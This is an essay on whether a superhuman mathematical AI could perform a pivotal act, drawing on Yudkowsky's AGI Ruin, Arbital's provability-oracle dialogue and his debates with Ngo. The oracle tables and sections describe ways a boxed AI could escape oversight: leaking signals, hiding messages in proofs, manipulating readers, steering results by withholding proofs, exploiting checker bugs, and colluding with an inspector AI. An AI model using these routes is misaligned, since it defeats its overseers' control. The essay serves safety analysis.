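# Whether a superhuman mathematical AI could enable a pivotal act

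## Pivotal acts and the claim that no weak AI could perform one

A pivotal act is an action that decisively improves humanity's chances of surviving advanced AI, usually by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous one. The term comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make powerful AI systems do what their builders intend. It originated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned of human extinction from AI for over two decades. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argue in a 2025 book that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*.

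Yudkowsky also holds that no AI weak enough to be harmless could perform a pivotal act. A superhuman mathematical AI is a natural candidate for an exception. An AI that only proves theorems needs no internet access or understanding of people, and it can write its proofs formally enough for a simple program to check every step. If proofs alone were enough for a pivotal act, the AI that humanity needs might be far easier to make safe than a general one. In a September 2021 conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, Yudkowsky said that such an act would immediately become the research to pursue, but he knew of none. During 2026, AI systems solved several of the most famous problems in mathematics, so they now have the mathematical skill, but a way to use it for a pivotal act is still missing.

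A weak AI, as the term is used here, lacks the ability to do serious damage, whatever its goals. Yudkowsky calls such a system "passively safe". In *The Problem*, MIRI expects weak AIs to mix subhuman and superhuman skills, so a program could outdo every living mathematician and still be weak. An AI with high ability in only one field is called narrow, while an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can learn and reason across most fields as well as people or better.

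### What counts as pivotal

In *Pivotal act*, a background article for alignment researchers on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as one that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. He marked the term as "guarded", meaning that readers should resist stretching it. In his example of such stretching, a researcher with a grant for AI safety writes a paper on driverless trucks and unemployment. The researcher argues that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI arms race. Each step may be true, but the paper is one small influence among a huge number and does not reduce the danger.

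A deck of cards illustrates the threshold for a pivotal act. A dealer turns over cards until an ace appears or some other card stops the game. Most cards are ordinary AI products, such as chess programs and voice assistants. The aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond human ability. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a catastrophe. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, even though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and one that makes the dealer 1% slower falls far short of the threshold.

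Yudkowsky's example of an act that would shift the odds is an AI scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the copies at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would have about 27 years to think for every day that passed outside. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would no longer be racing everyone else. Arbital also lists achievements that fall short of being pivotal: curing cancer, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and proving the Riemann Hypothesis, long the most famous open problem in mathematics. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

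One objection to the cut-off is that eighty cards worth one percentage point each would achieve as much as the single 10-to-90 card, if their effects added up. A commenter on LessWrong writer Raemon's post about the term called the threshold an artificial discontinuity and compared AI safety to nuclear power plant safety, which comes mostly from many layered defences. Another replied that AGI destroys the world by default and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future without some deliberate, major step. Raemon took a middle view, that many plans sound helpful but do not end the period of danger even when combined. That seems the best defence of the term, since a plan's author has to explain how the danger would end in order to meet the definition.

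Until November 2021, the Arbital article applied "pivotal" to any event that would save or ruin the distant future, including an AI wiping out humanity. Destroying the world looks much easier than saving it, but people who asked for the easiest pivotal act wanted one that would save it. On 16 November 2021, a participant in a thread on the forum LessWrong checked with Yudkowsky and then edited the article to limit the term to good events. "Existential catastrophe" now covers the bad ones. The edit also removed a clause under which an event could qualify by changing the conditions of a later win or loss. Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, recalled hearing the term only from 2020 on, and much more often once MIRI released its 2021 conversations, and suspected that most people had picked it up from context.

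### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (June 2022) is a list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. Items 5, 6 and 7 together form his argument that no weak AI could perform a pivotal act. The deadline for such an act comes from item 4, the claim that two years after the leading project becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to do the same.

In item 5, Yudkowsky argues that a system that is merely safe is useless. People keep asking him why nobody restricts AI to some harmless job. He answers that the job sometimes requires more dangerous thinking than it appears to. More often, the job is harmless, but doing it doesn't stop Facebook AI Research, his stock example of a careless rival, from destroying the world six months later.

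From this he draws item 6, which says that while only one or a few projects have AGI, they must use it for something large enough to stop everyone else. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most AI models. Nanosystems, hypothetical machines built at molecular scale, would be released in vast numbers to find the chips and melt them. Yudkowsky does not recommend this, because such machines would have to work in the open, among people and infrastructure, which makes them needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as "a mild overestimate" of the power that a real pivotal act would take. He also chose it because he can disown it, since he thinks every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people will discuss. In the November 2021 thread he said he could see an act less difficult than melting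 GPUs, but he did not name it there, so readers have to take on trust that the true minimum is only a little lower.

Item 6 of *AGI Ruin* also narrows the definition of a pivotal act to one that prevents other people from building an unaligned AGI. The Arbital article counts the fifty fast researchers because they would greatly improve the odds of solving alignment. A mathematical proof that suddenly made alignment easy might therefore meet the Arbital definition without meeting the one in *AGI Ruin*.

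Item 7 then rules out the comfortable option, which Yudkowsky calls a "pivotal weak act". Such an act would have to meet three conditions together:

- The AI that performs it is passively safe.
- It prevents any other AGI from destroying the world a year or so later.
- People cannot already do it without the AI.

The rivals do not want to be stopped, and they are roughly as capable as the people trying to stop them. Those people are waiting for an AI because they cannot do it unaided, so they need a system that can do things they were nowhere near working out for themselves. Yudkowsky writes that "there are no pivotal weak acts," concluding that no such system is weak enough to be safe.

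### Four cases

| Case | Harmless through weakness? | Stops rivals in time? | Beyond people today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sponge | Yes | No | No |
| An AI that argues well on social media | Probably | No, in Yudkowsky's view | Partly, in scale |
| A nanosystem that burns all GPUs | No | Yes, if it keeps working | Yes |
| Nuclear strikes on every chip factory | Requires no AI | Disputed | No |

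The sponge is Yudkowsky's joke about treating safety as the only goal. He also came up with the social media example, in which he imagined GPT-4, then unreleased, giving scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He judged that this would be "cool" and change nothing about the next reckless project. That is a political forecast, and it is less certain than the judgment about the sponge, because the arguments would stop rivals if they persuaded governments to shut such projects down.

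The GPU-burner stops rivals only because it is so powerful. Commenters in the 2021 thread pointed out that ordinary processors can do much of the work GPUs do, and that chip designers would study the machines and disguise new hardware from them. The reply was that anyone able to deploy such a swarm could also take the further steps needed to keep development stopped. The act therefore requires a lasting ability to overrule everyone else on Earth, which is far from passive safety.

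The chip-factory case came from a commenter who thought it ridiculous that only a dangerous AI could come up with a pivotal act. The commenter gave the example of launching a nuclear weapon at every semiconductor factory on Earth, which a person of average intelligence could have thought of. Yudkowsky answered that this was big but not pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories, or better algorithms would let the surviving GPUs run AGI, and the world would be in the same position. The commenter replied that anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years should regard ten more years as pivotal, because they would multiply the time for solving alignment by between five and twenty.

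The commenter's arithmetic is right, and the argument is a serious one if the forecast is short enough, but it leaves out what happens during the ten years. A participant in the later discussion of Raemon's post pointed out that a delay of a few years can be pivotal if it comes with a plan for using those years to reach a good outcome, and that otherwise the act's effect has to last as long as the work takes. The effects in Yudkowsky's own examples are open-ended. The strike proposal included no such plan, and it would have killed a great many people to gain the time. Even if it counted as pivotal, it would not be a pivotal weak act, because governments with nuclear arsenals could carry it out today without AI.

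### How much item 7 establishes

Item 7 of *AGI Ruin* is a judgement about how much power a pivotal act takes, backed by a search that found no such act a weak AI could perform. It is worded like a theorem, stating that no such act exists and that there is no reason why one should. But Yudkowsky says in the preamble that he is not making claims about what is impossible in principle, and the Arbital article leaves open the possibility that some reader will find a "spectacularly clever" use for a proof-only oracle, a sealed AI that reports only whether it has proved a theorem people chose beforehand.

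The failure to find a pivotal weak act is modest evidence that none exists. Yudkowsky says that such acts remain unknown "not for want of people looking for them", but few people can have looked. The wider community had been using the term for about two years when he wrote, and one sceptical commenter guessed that the "researchers" in the Arbital article were half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. They were also searching before any AI could settle famous open problems. A participant in the 2021 thread argued that if people of ordinary ability could think of a workable pivotal act, somebody would already be carrying it out. The reply was that, by this reasoning, nobody could ever invent anything. Both arguments go too far. Years of failure by interested people should lower hopes of finding such an act, but how much depends on how many of the possibilities they considered.

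The judgement about power has attracted more criticism. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who accepts much of Yudkowsky's list, rejected the whole idea of a pivotal act in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that aligned AIs could greatly reduce the risk without any single decisive step, by speeding up alignment research, demonstrating the danger convincingly, and using up the easy opportunities that a hostile AI would need in order to grow. Andrew Critch makes a related case for change through many institutions. Christiano also thought ordinary policy influence was much more likely to work than Yudkowsky's overall odds of survival implied, although such a success would be historically unusual. Yudkowsky regards such measures as far too weak. This disagreement is about governments and companies, and item 7 does not settle it.

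Eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team recorded their views the same year in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), and listed item 7 among the points that divided them most. Those who commented in agreement attached conditions, for instance that a pivotal act really does have to prevent any other AGI from coming into existence. One disagreed outright, arguing that there may be engineering solutions that don't involve "high general-purpose agency", the broad ability to pursue goals in the world. A theorem prover would be an obvious candidate for producing such a solution.

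The deadlines in *AGI Ruin* run from six months to three years, but a weak act would have a much better chance if rivals were a decade behind. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (lc, 2026), by a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, argues that training a leading model now takes the cooperation of so many people that governments could hold AI back for more than two years if they were serious, even as algorithms improved. Left alone, though, rivals do seem to follow quickly. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 forecast of AGI by 2027, identifies the prediction that open-source models would fade as the forecast's clearest miss. So Yudkowsky seems right that competitors catch up when nobody stops them, but it is less clear that nobody could stop them. Since 2023 his own institute, MIRI, has worked for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human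 AI, partly because governments seemed more likely to act than before. If such an agreement can stop competitors, a weak AI that made one much more likely would come close to performing the weak pivotal act that item 7 says does not exist.

The argument's last step, from "people could not have done this themselves" to "the system that does it is dangerous", matters most for mathematics. This step needs a further premise, because chess programs do what no person can and threaten nobody. Yudkowsky supplies the premise in item 8, which says that skill at problems people want solved readily carries over to problems they would rather an AI did not solve. Without it, a superhuman theorem prover could do what people cannot and still be passively safe, although a pivotal act would also require a theorem whose proof stops the rivals.

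## What a machine that only proves theorems could change

The proof-only oracle comes from a dialogue between two invented characters, Alice and Bob, in Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*. Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions, because that sounds safe. Bob replies that its safety would be limited by how well its builders could give it the goal of answering questions and nothing else, which is hard to write down precisely. The restriction can also make the AI less useful. An AI that could act in the world and build nanotechnology, which Bob calls a genie, might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while. An oracle that was 0.01% safer than a genie but much less useful would be a worse choice. If the oracle could write the code for a genie, it would be just as useful, but no easier to build safely.

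Alice then adds restrictions one at a time.

| Alice's restriction | Bob's objection |
| --- | --- |
| The AI sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link for its answers. | Currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber. |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware. | It can manipulate the people who read its answers. |
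| Nobody tells it that humans exist. | It can deduce a great deal from its own code. |
| It answers in a few bits, each a single yes or no. | The moment at which it answers also carries information. |
| The operators control the timing. | A few bits seem too few to do anything interesting. |
| They ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger. | It could coordinate with future AIs, so its answer might favour a hostile one. |
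| It proves theorems that people chose beforehand. A verifier outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the verifier. | This might be safe, but it is useless. |

In the final design, the AI looks for a proof from the Zermelo-Fraenkel axioms, the rules of set theory on which most of mathematics rests. People see a 1 if the verifier accepts the proof and a 0 otherwise. Nobody reads the proof itself, which matters because the AI could hide a message in a long one. If the verifier works, a false statement can never get a 1, so the AI can influence the output only by withholding a proof it could have given.

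Bob grants that the complete system "might actually work". Alice suggests asking it whether the Riemann Hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that the box could take mathematics further than humans would in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields would be decades ahead, but says that MIRI's own field would be ahead by only a week or perhaps a month. He says its researchers rarely had an exact theorem in mind without knowing whether it was true, and when they did, they stayed unsure for about a week. Most of their work was thinking up the theorems.

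Alice's last idea is to let the AI suggest theorems, for instance by outlining a tiling agent, MIRI's term for an AI that builds successors with the same goals. This brings the danger back, because an AI that picks the theorem also picks the framework it describes, and researchers might build the next AI on that framework. Every step of the proof could be valid while the design contained a trick that let the AI take over later. The verifier would not prevent this, because the harm would come from which true theorem the AI chose.

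Bob's estimate of a month is one insider's impression of one institute's research. Fields with many precise statements to prove, such as formally verified software, would gain more. But Alice has not met his challenge, because she has not named a theorem whose proof would make the world safe.

### Recovering a design from yes-or-no answers

Getting only one bit per question limits the box's usefulness less than it seems to. A commenter on the Arbital page notes that the box is roughly equivalent to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any setting of the yes/no variables in a formula makes it true. If the AI always does its best, the commenter adds, people can get the solution itself bit by bit, starting by asking whether there is one that begins with 1, or with 0.

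For example, four yes-or-no answers are enough to solve a small problem with three variables, A, B and C, and three conditions: at least one of A and B is true, C is true whenever A is, and B and C are not both true. The first question is whether any solution exists, and the answer is yes. The second is whether there is a solution with A true. There is, so A stays true. The third is whether there is one with A and B both true. There isn't, because A requires C and C excludes B, so B must be false. The fourth is whether there is one with A true, B false and C true. The answer is yes, which completes the solution.

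A formula with 100 variables has 2<sup>100</sup> possible settings, about a million trillion trillion, which is far too many to try one by one. The same procedure recovers a solution with 101 answers, one to establish that a solution exists and one more for each variable. A "no" is as informative as a "yes", because a solution is already known to exist and must then give that variable the other value.

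The variables can describe anything people can specify formally. They might describe how the parts of a circuit connect, while the formula requires the circuit to do its job with a limited number of parts. The 101 answers then give a working design, which anyone can check against the formula. A design with a million variables would take a million and one answers.

Bob is therefore too quick to call a theorem-proving machine useless. Its usefulness is limited by what people can specify. Engineers can write a formula for a circuit, but nobody knows how to write one for a machine that stops every dangerous AI project and does no other harm.

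The commenter also warns that an AI can cause trouble by sometimes declining to answer. If the AI finds a proof whenever one exists, the formula determines every answer, and the AI can't influence which solution comes out. But suppose that the first variable could be either 1 or 0, and the AI withholds its proof for 1. The operators then try 0 and get a proof. Their final design will satisfy the formula, but the AI has chosen the variable's value. It can do this again at every variable where both values remain possible. In the extreme case, it could pick any one of 2<sup>100</sup> solutions, including one with a flaw that the formula fails to exclude.

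The operators could demand a proof that a solution exists or a proof that none does, and stop if they got neither. But proofs that no solution exists can be enormously long, so the operators couldn't tell whether the AI had tried and failed or had refused. Whether it always does its best depends on its goals, which the sealed box was supposed to make irrelevant.

### What a proof checker can confirm

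Item 30 of *AGI Ruin* extends the case against pivotal weak acts to plans in which people check an AI's output before using it. Yudkowsky argues that any pivotal act people can't already perform must rely on facts about the world that the AI has worked out and people have not, so people could not predict everything its plan would do. If they could, he says, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field. He concludes that no AGI output is both "humanly checkable" and enough to save the world.

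Two later items support this. Item 36 gives the example of someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the correct design for an air conditioner. That person would not understand why the air came out cold, because the design relies on physical laws unknown at the time. Item 35 is an argument against using a second AI as the inspector, because the two might agree to share the gains from letting a bad design through.

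Yudkowsky's inference from "people can check it" to "the AI is weaker than people" fails in mathematics, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A simple program can confirm a proof that no human could have produced, and the AI can't bargain with the program because it has no goals. His conclusion may still hold, because a pivotal act has to do something in the world and a theorem only describes a formal object.

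The computer scientist Bill Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, worries less about bugs in Lean, the language in which most AI systems now write checkable proofs, than about mistakes in translating a theorem into it, which could lead Lean to verify a theorem that nobody meant to prove. Experts can guard against this for a famous conjecture because many people have studied its formal version. A specification for a new kind of machine would not have had that scrutiny. It would also depend on a model of the machine's surroundings. A proof that a nanosystem stops copying itself after ten generations would hold for the chemistry in the model, which might differ from real chemistry. Even a design that did exactly what its specification required could be disastrous if someone misused it.

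Bugs in the checker also matter if the AI is hostile. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that faults in Lean's core have in the past allowed proofs that 0 equals 1, and thinks that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. He saw no sign of this happening. As of November 2026, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a Lean certificate, while several without one had failed. Alice's box would be more exposed to such bugs than ordinary mathematics because it destroys the proof, so nobody could find out how a false theorem had received a 1.

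### The "Math AIs" plan

Yudkowsky once described a case in which proving a theorem would be enough for a pivotal act. In his example, aliens promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as they receive a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a well-known statement about whole numbers. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, a forum post from April 2022, quotes the example and considers what could replace the aliens in the real world, mainly money.

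The plan begins by using a mathematical AI to earn $100 billion or more in fields such as finance, nuclear energy and materials science. The money would pay for a private or multinational intelligence agency that looked for dangerous AGI research. The agency would then build support for an international ban and help to enforce it. The post puts the annual budget of the US National Security Agency at $10 billion, so $100 billion could fund an agency of that size for ten years. The AI would also help directly by attacking widely used encryption and finding unknown flaws in software. The plan might also restrict the most advanced chips to closely monitored cloud providers.

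The author had called an earlier version "a stupid plan", hoping others would improve it, and admitted thinking much less about the ban than about the money.

One commenter objected that these were two plans, one to make a lot of money and one to save the world with it. The commenter said that many technically skilled people were already trying to get rich with AI, and that the money was more likely to come from a billionaire or a government. The author agreed, and added that a rich backer could start at once without waiting for the AI. But if the plan needs only money, people could carry it out without AI, so it fails one of the conditions for a pivotal weak act.

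Another commenter warned that an AI earning such sums would attract thieves, some of whom would use valuable secret software exploits to steal it. The author proposed keeping it in a shielded enclosure with no internet connection, so that only a state could steal it, but states would have good reason to want a machine that breaks encryption.

The plan also gives up much of what made Alice's box safe. Its AI has to answer questions and be strong in computer science, and its operators would use the contents of its proofs in markets and spying. The ban is the step that would stop rival projects, and it depends on diplomacy.

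### The Riemann proof as a test

Alice's first question for the box was the Riemann Hypothesis, and Arbital lists a proof of it as a non-pivotal achievement. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof made with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages.

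The next day, volunteers certified the result in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the statement of the hypothesis that specialists had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

For a while, mathematicians were in much the same position as Alice's operators, with a trustworthy 1 and a proof that nobody understood. The 1 alone told them little. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that they had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, and hundreds of papers and books had already explored what would follow. Aaronson thinks an earlier AI proof of a weaker version carried most of the consequences for number theory. Mathematicians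 now want the new ideas inside the proof, which Alice's thermite would have destroyed. Aaronson expects that explaining and reconstructing them will probably take years.

Rival AI projects carried on after the Riemann proof. Three days later, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which researchers had long regarded as an easier problem to solve on the way to P versus NP. Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Arbital's classification looks right so far, although two weeks is a short test.

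Yudkowsky called the Riemann proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" and compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of 15% enriched uranium. Williams also considers the possibility that the skill needed for the proof does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding.

A single theorem is a weak test of Alice's larger claim about centuries of progress arriving at once. OpenAI came closer to that on 6 October 2026, when it released 372 results together. Three days later, in an update to *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of them. One result was a faster method for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, which broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. The gain comes from raising a logarithm in the running time to a power of about 0.9999999999999.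 On a billion data points, that would save less than a trillionth of the work, even if the new method had no extra overhead.

Aaronson added that anyone who harps on this misunderstands how mathematics eventually advances science and technology. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers would find new uses for them, some of them practical. The computer scientist Mark Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, also grants that most theorems have no direct application, and says their significance comes from the value people assign to them.

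Aaronson is probably right about the long run, but this does not make Alice's argument sound. The benefits would arrive over years, and people building dangerous AI could use them as freely as anyone else. They might even gain the most. Williams notes that solving the Riemann Hypothesis seems similar to the mathematical optimisation that makes AI models more capable.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

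Cryptography is a harder case for Bob, because a mathematical result can let someone read other people's secrets. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They said the findings do not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers and rests on different mathematics.

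The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. Officials took the matter seriously but described it inconsistently. On 2 December, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat", while three federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

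The episode suggests a use for one-bit answers that Bob overlooked. "There is a method that breaks this cipher in fewer than a given number of steps" is a precise statement, and a 1 from the box would be reason enough to replace the cipher without anyone learning the method. The two companies have told the public little more than that such a method exists. The operators would need to limit further questions, since a long enough series could recover the method bit by bit.

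So mathematics alone can give a group a strategic advantage, as the "Math AIs" plan assumed when it proposed attacking encryption, but it does not stop a rival AI project. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and their statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs", so no group can count on being the only one that knows. The remedy is already public, and each system that adopts it reduces the advantage. A group that kept such a discovery secret might be able to spy on its rivals until they changed their encryption, but it would need another way to shut them down.

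## Whether mathematical or engineering skill can be kept narrow

An AI that outdoes every mathematician is too weak to be dangerous only if its skill stays within mathematics. Item 8 of *AGI Ruin* says it would not. Ngo and Yudkowsky had already argued about this on 5 September 2021, in a text chat that Soares moderated. Yudkowsky later asked readers not to treat any one argument as his main idea, because what he says in such conversations depends on what the other person doubts.

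### Shallow and deep problem-solving

Ngo imagined training an AI on theorems, perhaps with one system setting the problems and another solving them. He expected such an AI could become far better than people at proofs without having any goals about the world. He cited GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do many reasoning tasks but showed little sign of pursuing goals.

Yudkowsky replied that this intuition is predictably biased, because someone who doesn't know what it takes to prove a theorem will imagine that the abilities involved are more separate than they are. People do mathematics by reusing abilities their ancestors needed for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. An AI that learned the same general methods from proving theorems might also apply them to toolmaking and dealing with people. He admitted that he had never had much luck explaining what these methods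 are, which is a gap because item 8 depends on them.

Yudkowsky distinguished two ways of being good at something. A system with shallow patterns has memorised many cases and does well on anything close to them, while a system with deep patterns has a general method that still works on unfamiliar problems. One way to tell them apart is to give the system a problem slightly outside its training and see if it fails. A shallow system might know 27 × 18 but not the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky added that Codex, OpenAI's programming model, had already shown these two skills to be very close together.

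His analogy for deep patterns is a self-driving car. Nobody can build a system that is very good at driving red cars but unable to drive blue ones, because training finds patterns that work for both. Builders can at most ask for a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Item 8 makes the same claim about problem-solving in general.

The analogy illustrates the claim but does not support it, because a car's colour doesn't affect how anyone drives it, whereas manipulating a person takes knowledge that theorems don't contain. Yudkowsky had better evidence from an old debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training for each field. People design cars without having a car-design region in the brain, and GPT-3 generalised even more than Yudkowsky had argued it should.

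Yudkowsky also conceded that there would be a "plausible though not certain" way to save the world if aliens offered to trade an aligned superintelligence for one machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture. People could try to build a shallow mind that memorised huge numbers of proof patterns through self-play. It would never understand mathematics as deeply as people do, but a vast memory and a deep search might be enough for a theorem only mildly beyond human reach.

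Yudkowsky later described the design of a shallow prover in more detail. Human mathematicians constantly set themselves goals, such as proving one statement on the way to another. In a shallow prover, a network like GPT-3 would suggest steps, and a separate program would direct the search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for chess and Go. The search program might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself. Yudkowsky warned that the design might not work in practice, but said his model of intelligence didn't rule it out.

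Ngo and Yudkowsky agree less than they seem to. Ngo wanted a mind that understood mathematics more deeply than people do and understood little else, while Yudkowsky had allowed only for one that understood mathematics less deeply and searched much more.

### Ngo's case for separable abilities

Ngo argued that people seek power because their ancestors had to survive in a harsh environment and compete within tribes. The genome is also too small to pass on what parents have learned, so each child has to learn about the world afresh, which rewards initiative and general learning. Training on mathematics creates none of these pressures. Evolution did very little to make people good at science, so it should be much easier to build an AI that is exceptional at science than one that is exceptional at taking over the world.

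Yudkowsky accepted most of Ngo's points about biology and broadly agreed with his conclusion. But he replied that until Ngo knew what doing science and taking over have in common, he would overestimate how far an AI could go in science without taking over. Yudkowsky thought that an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably not destroy the world if it were only as intelligent as a village idiot, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

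Ngo answered that ignorance also biases people the other way, because we lump human abilities together when we don't know the mechanisms behind them. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Ngo seems right. Not knowing how theorem-proving works is no reason to expect it to be more entangled with other skills rather than less, so the question has to be answered by looking at what actual systems can do.

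In a 2022 sequel, Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to making a testable prediction. Ngo pointed out that a village idiot and Einstein have brains of almost the same design. If narrow training could produce an AI that was better at science than the village idiot but never as good as Einstein, its limit would fall within a suspiciously small range. Yudkowsky replied that he suspected the limit was below the village idiot. He said a future model might argue as well as an economics professor by repeating arguments it had read, and still be unable to do science. He wanted to know whether its points would be new.

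### From checked proofs to alignment research

Ngo chose theorem-proving as the clearest case, but the pivotal act he hoped for was a breakthrough in alignment research. The conversation covered several tasks that fall between the two.

| Task | What it adds | Yudkowsky on a pivotal act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proving chosen theorems, checked by machine | Nothing further | Knows of none |
| Explaining data that others have collected | Human judges and a model of the real world | Sees none |
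| Doing active science | Planning of experiments | Names none |
| Building nanosystems | Machines that must work in the physical world | Possible, and lethally dangerous |
| Solving alignment | AI code and detailed human psychology | More dangerous still |

A program can check a proof, but people have to judge a scientific explanation. An AI trained on their judgments may learn to produce explanations that people rate highly, whether or not those explanations are true. Science also requires hypotheses about the real world, so a scientific AI has to model that world, which a purely mathematical AI might not need to do. An AI that designs its own experiments must also search for actions that will produce the information it wants. Searching for actions that achieve other goals takes much the same kind of thinking.

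Ngo saw an AI's knowledge of its own situation and its influence over the world as matters of degree. An AI reading files from a particle collider knows far less about its own situation than one controlling a body, and a scientist needs much less influence over the world than a chief executive. Yudkowsky replied that the underlying facilities matter more than the amount, just as someone in the sixteenth century would find making one mRNA vaccine nearly as hard as making a hundred million.

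Ngo then suggested an AI that could reason well for hours or days but lost track of its reasoning after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer. Yudkowsky considered such limits an obvious way to reduce the danger, but didn't trust them to make the AI safe. For example, one language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens, the word fragments such models read, could then handle passages of about 4,000.

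He granted that explaining collider data would be meaningfully less dangerous than active science, but objected that it would save nobody. Each step down to a safer task removes some of the AI's ability to act on the world, the same ability it would need to stop a rival.

Yudkowsky puts alignment research last on his list, although its output might be only text. Ngo had described it as solving an intellectual problem rather than achieving an outcome. Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its builders call it. He hoped that if humanity survived, it would do so by running a superintelligence no further than engineering nanosystems, without asking it to write AI code or model human minds in detail.

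### Narrow engineering

In Arbital's brain-scanning example, people try to restrict the AI in this way. It is allowed to design molecular machines but not to model human minds in great detail. They ask it for a device that scans brains and runs them quickly and accurately, and it must get the design right without simulating a whole brain as a test. Fifty scanned researchers running at 10,000 times normal speed would do 500,000 researcher-years of work per calendar year.

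The plan would help somewhat less than that figure suggests. The researchers could think and check proofs at full speed, but they would wait more than a year of their own time for an experiment that took an hour in the outside world. The plan therefore suits alignment research best if most of the work is theory. Arbital also lists a way brain scanning could end in catastrophe, in which a complete scan reveals how the cortex works and somebody quickly builds an unaligned AI on the same principles.

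Rob Bensinger of MIRI prefers a version with thousands of very fast emulations of the best thinkers, who would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. They would stop rivals directly, as *AGI Ruin* requires of a pivotal act, whereas Arbital's fifty researchers would use their time to solve alignment. Bensinger's proposal begins with an AGI building the emulations, so he does not claim that a weak AI would be enough.

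Enhancing human intelligence is another candidate. Arbital counts it as pivotal if the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than anyone alive today. An expensive and unreliable gain of five IQ points would not count, and a widely used gene therapy that raised everyone to the equivalent of IQ 120 would be a borderline case. Methods that work only on embryos have a timing problem, because the children would take about two decades to grow up and Yudkowsky's deadlines are a few years at most.

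All these plans need an AI that is very good at biology or nanotechnology, and people disagree about whether it could be bad at everything else. In a forum discussion of *AGI Ruin*, one participant expected that any AI able to design working nanotechnology would also be far better than people at hacking and could plan around its operators. Another replied that this assumes the AI learns all these skills together. The second participant hoped for an AI that was superhuman at nanotechnology but no better than people at anything else dangerous, and thought it might be enough for a pivotal act. The first agreed that this was worth hoping for, but said that people would have to monitor the AI's internal state and shape what it learned, because locking up a system nobody understood would be nowhere near safe enough.

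AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives some support to the hope that engineering skill can be kept narrow. It is a narrow system, and protein folding is a real part of molecular engineering. *AGI Ruin* says that critics who doubted even a superintelligence could solve protein folding have gone quieter since AlphaFold 2. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large collection of known protein structures, and there is no such collection of working nanosystems for an AI to learn from.

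Item 11 of *AGI Ruin* addresses that difference. It argues that an AI can't practise by failing to build nanotechnology a million times, because that would be too expensive, or by trying a thousand times to burn all GPUs, because people would notice. The AI would have to succeed at something far from its training, which requires the deep patterns that make narrowness doubtful. Item 9 adds that an AI carrying out a pivotal act must already be able to kill everyone, so its safety has to come from its design. Yudkowsky compares such an AI to a nuclear core that melts down unless people actively maintain it. On this view, forbidding the brain-scanning AI to model minds may make it safer, but it could still build molecular machines.

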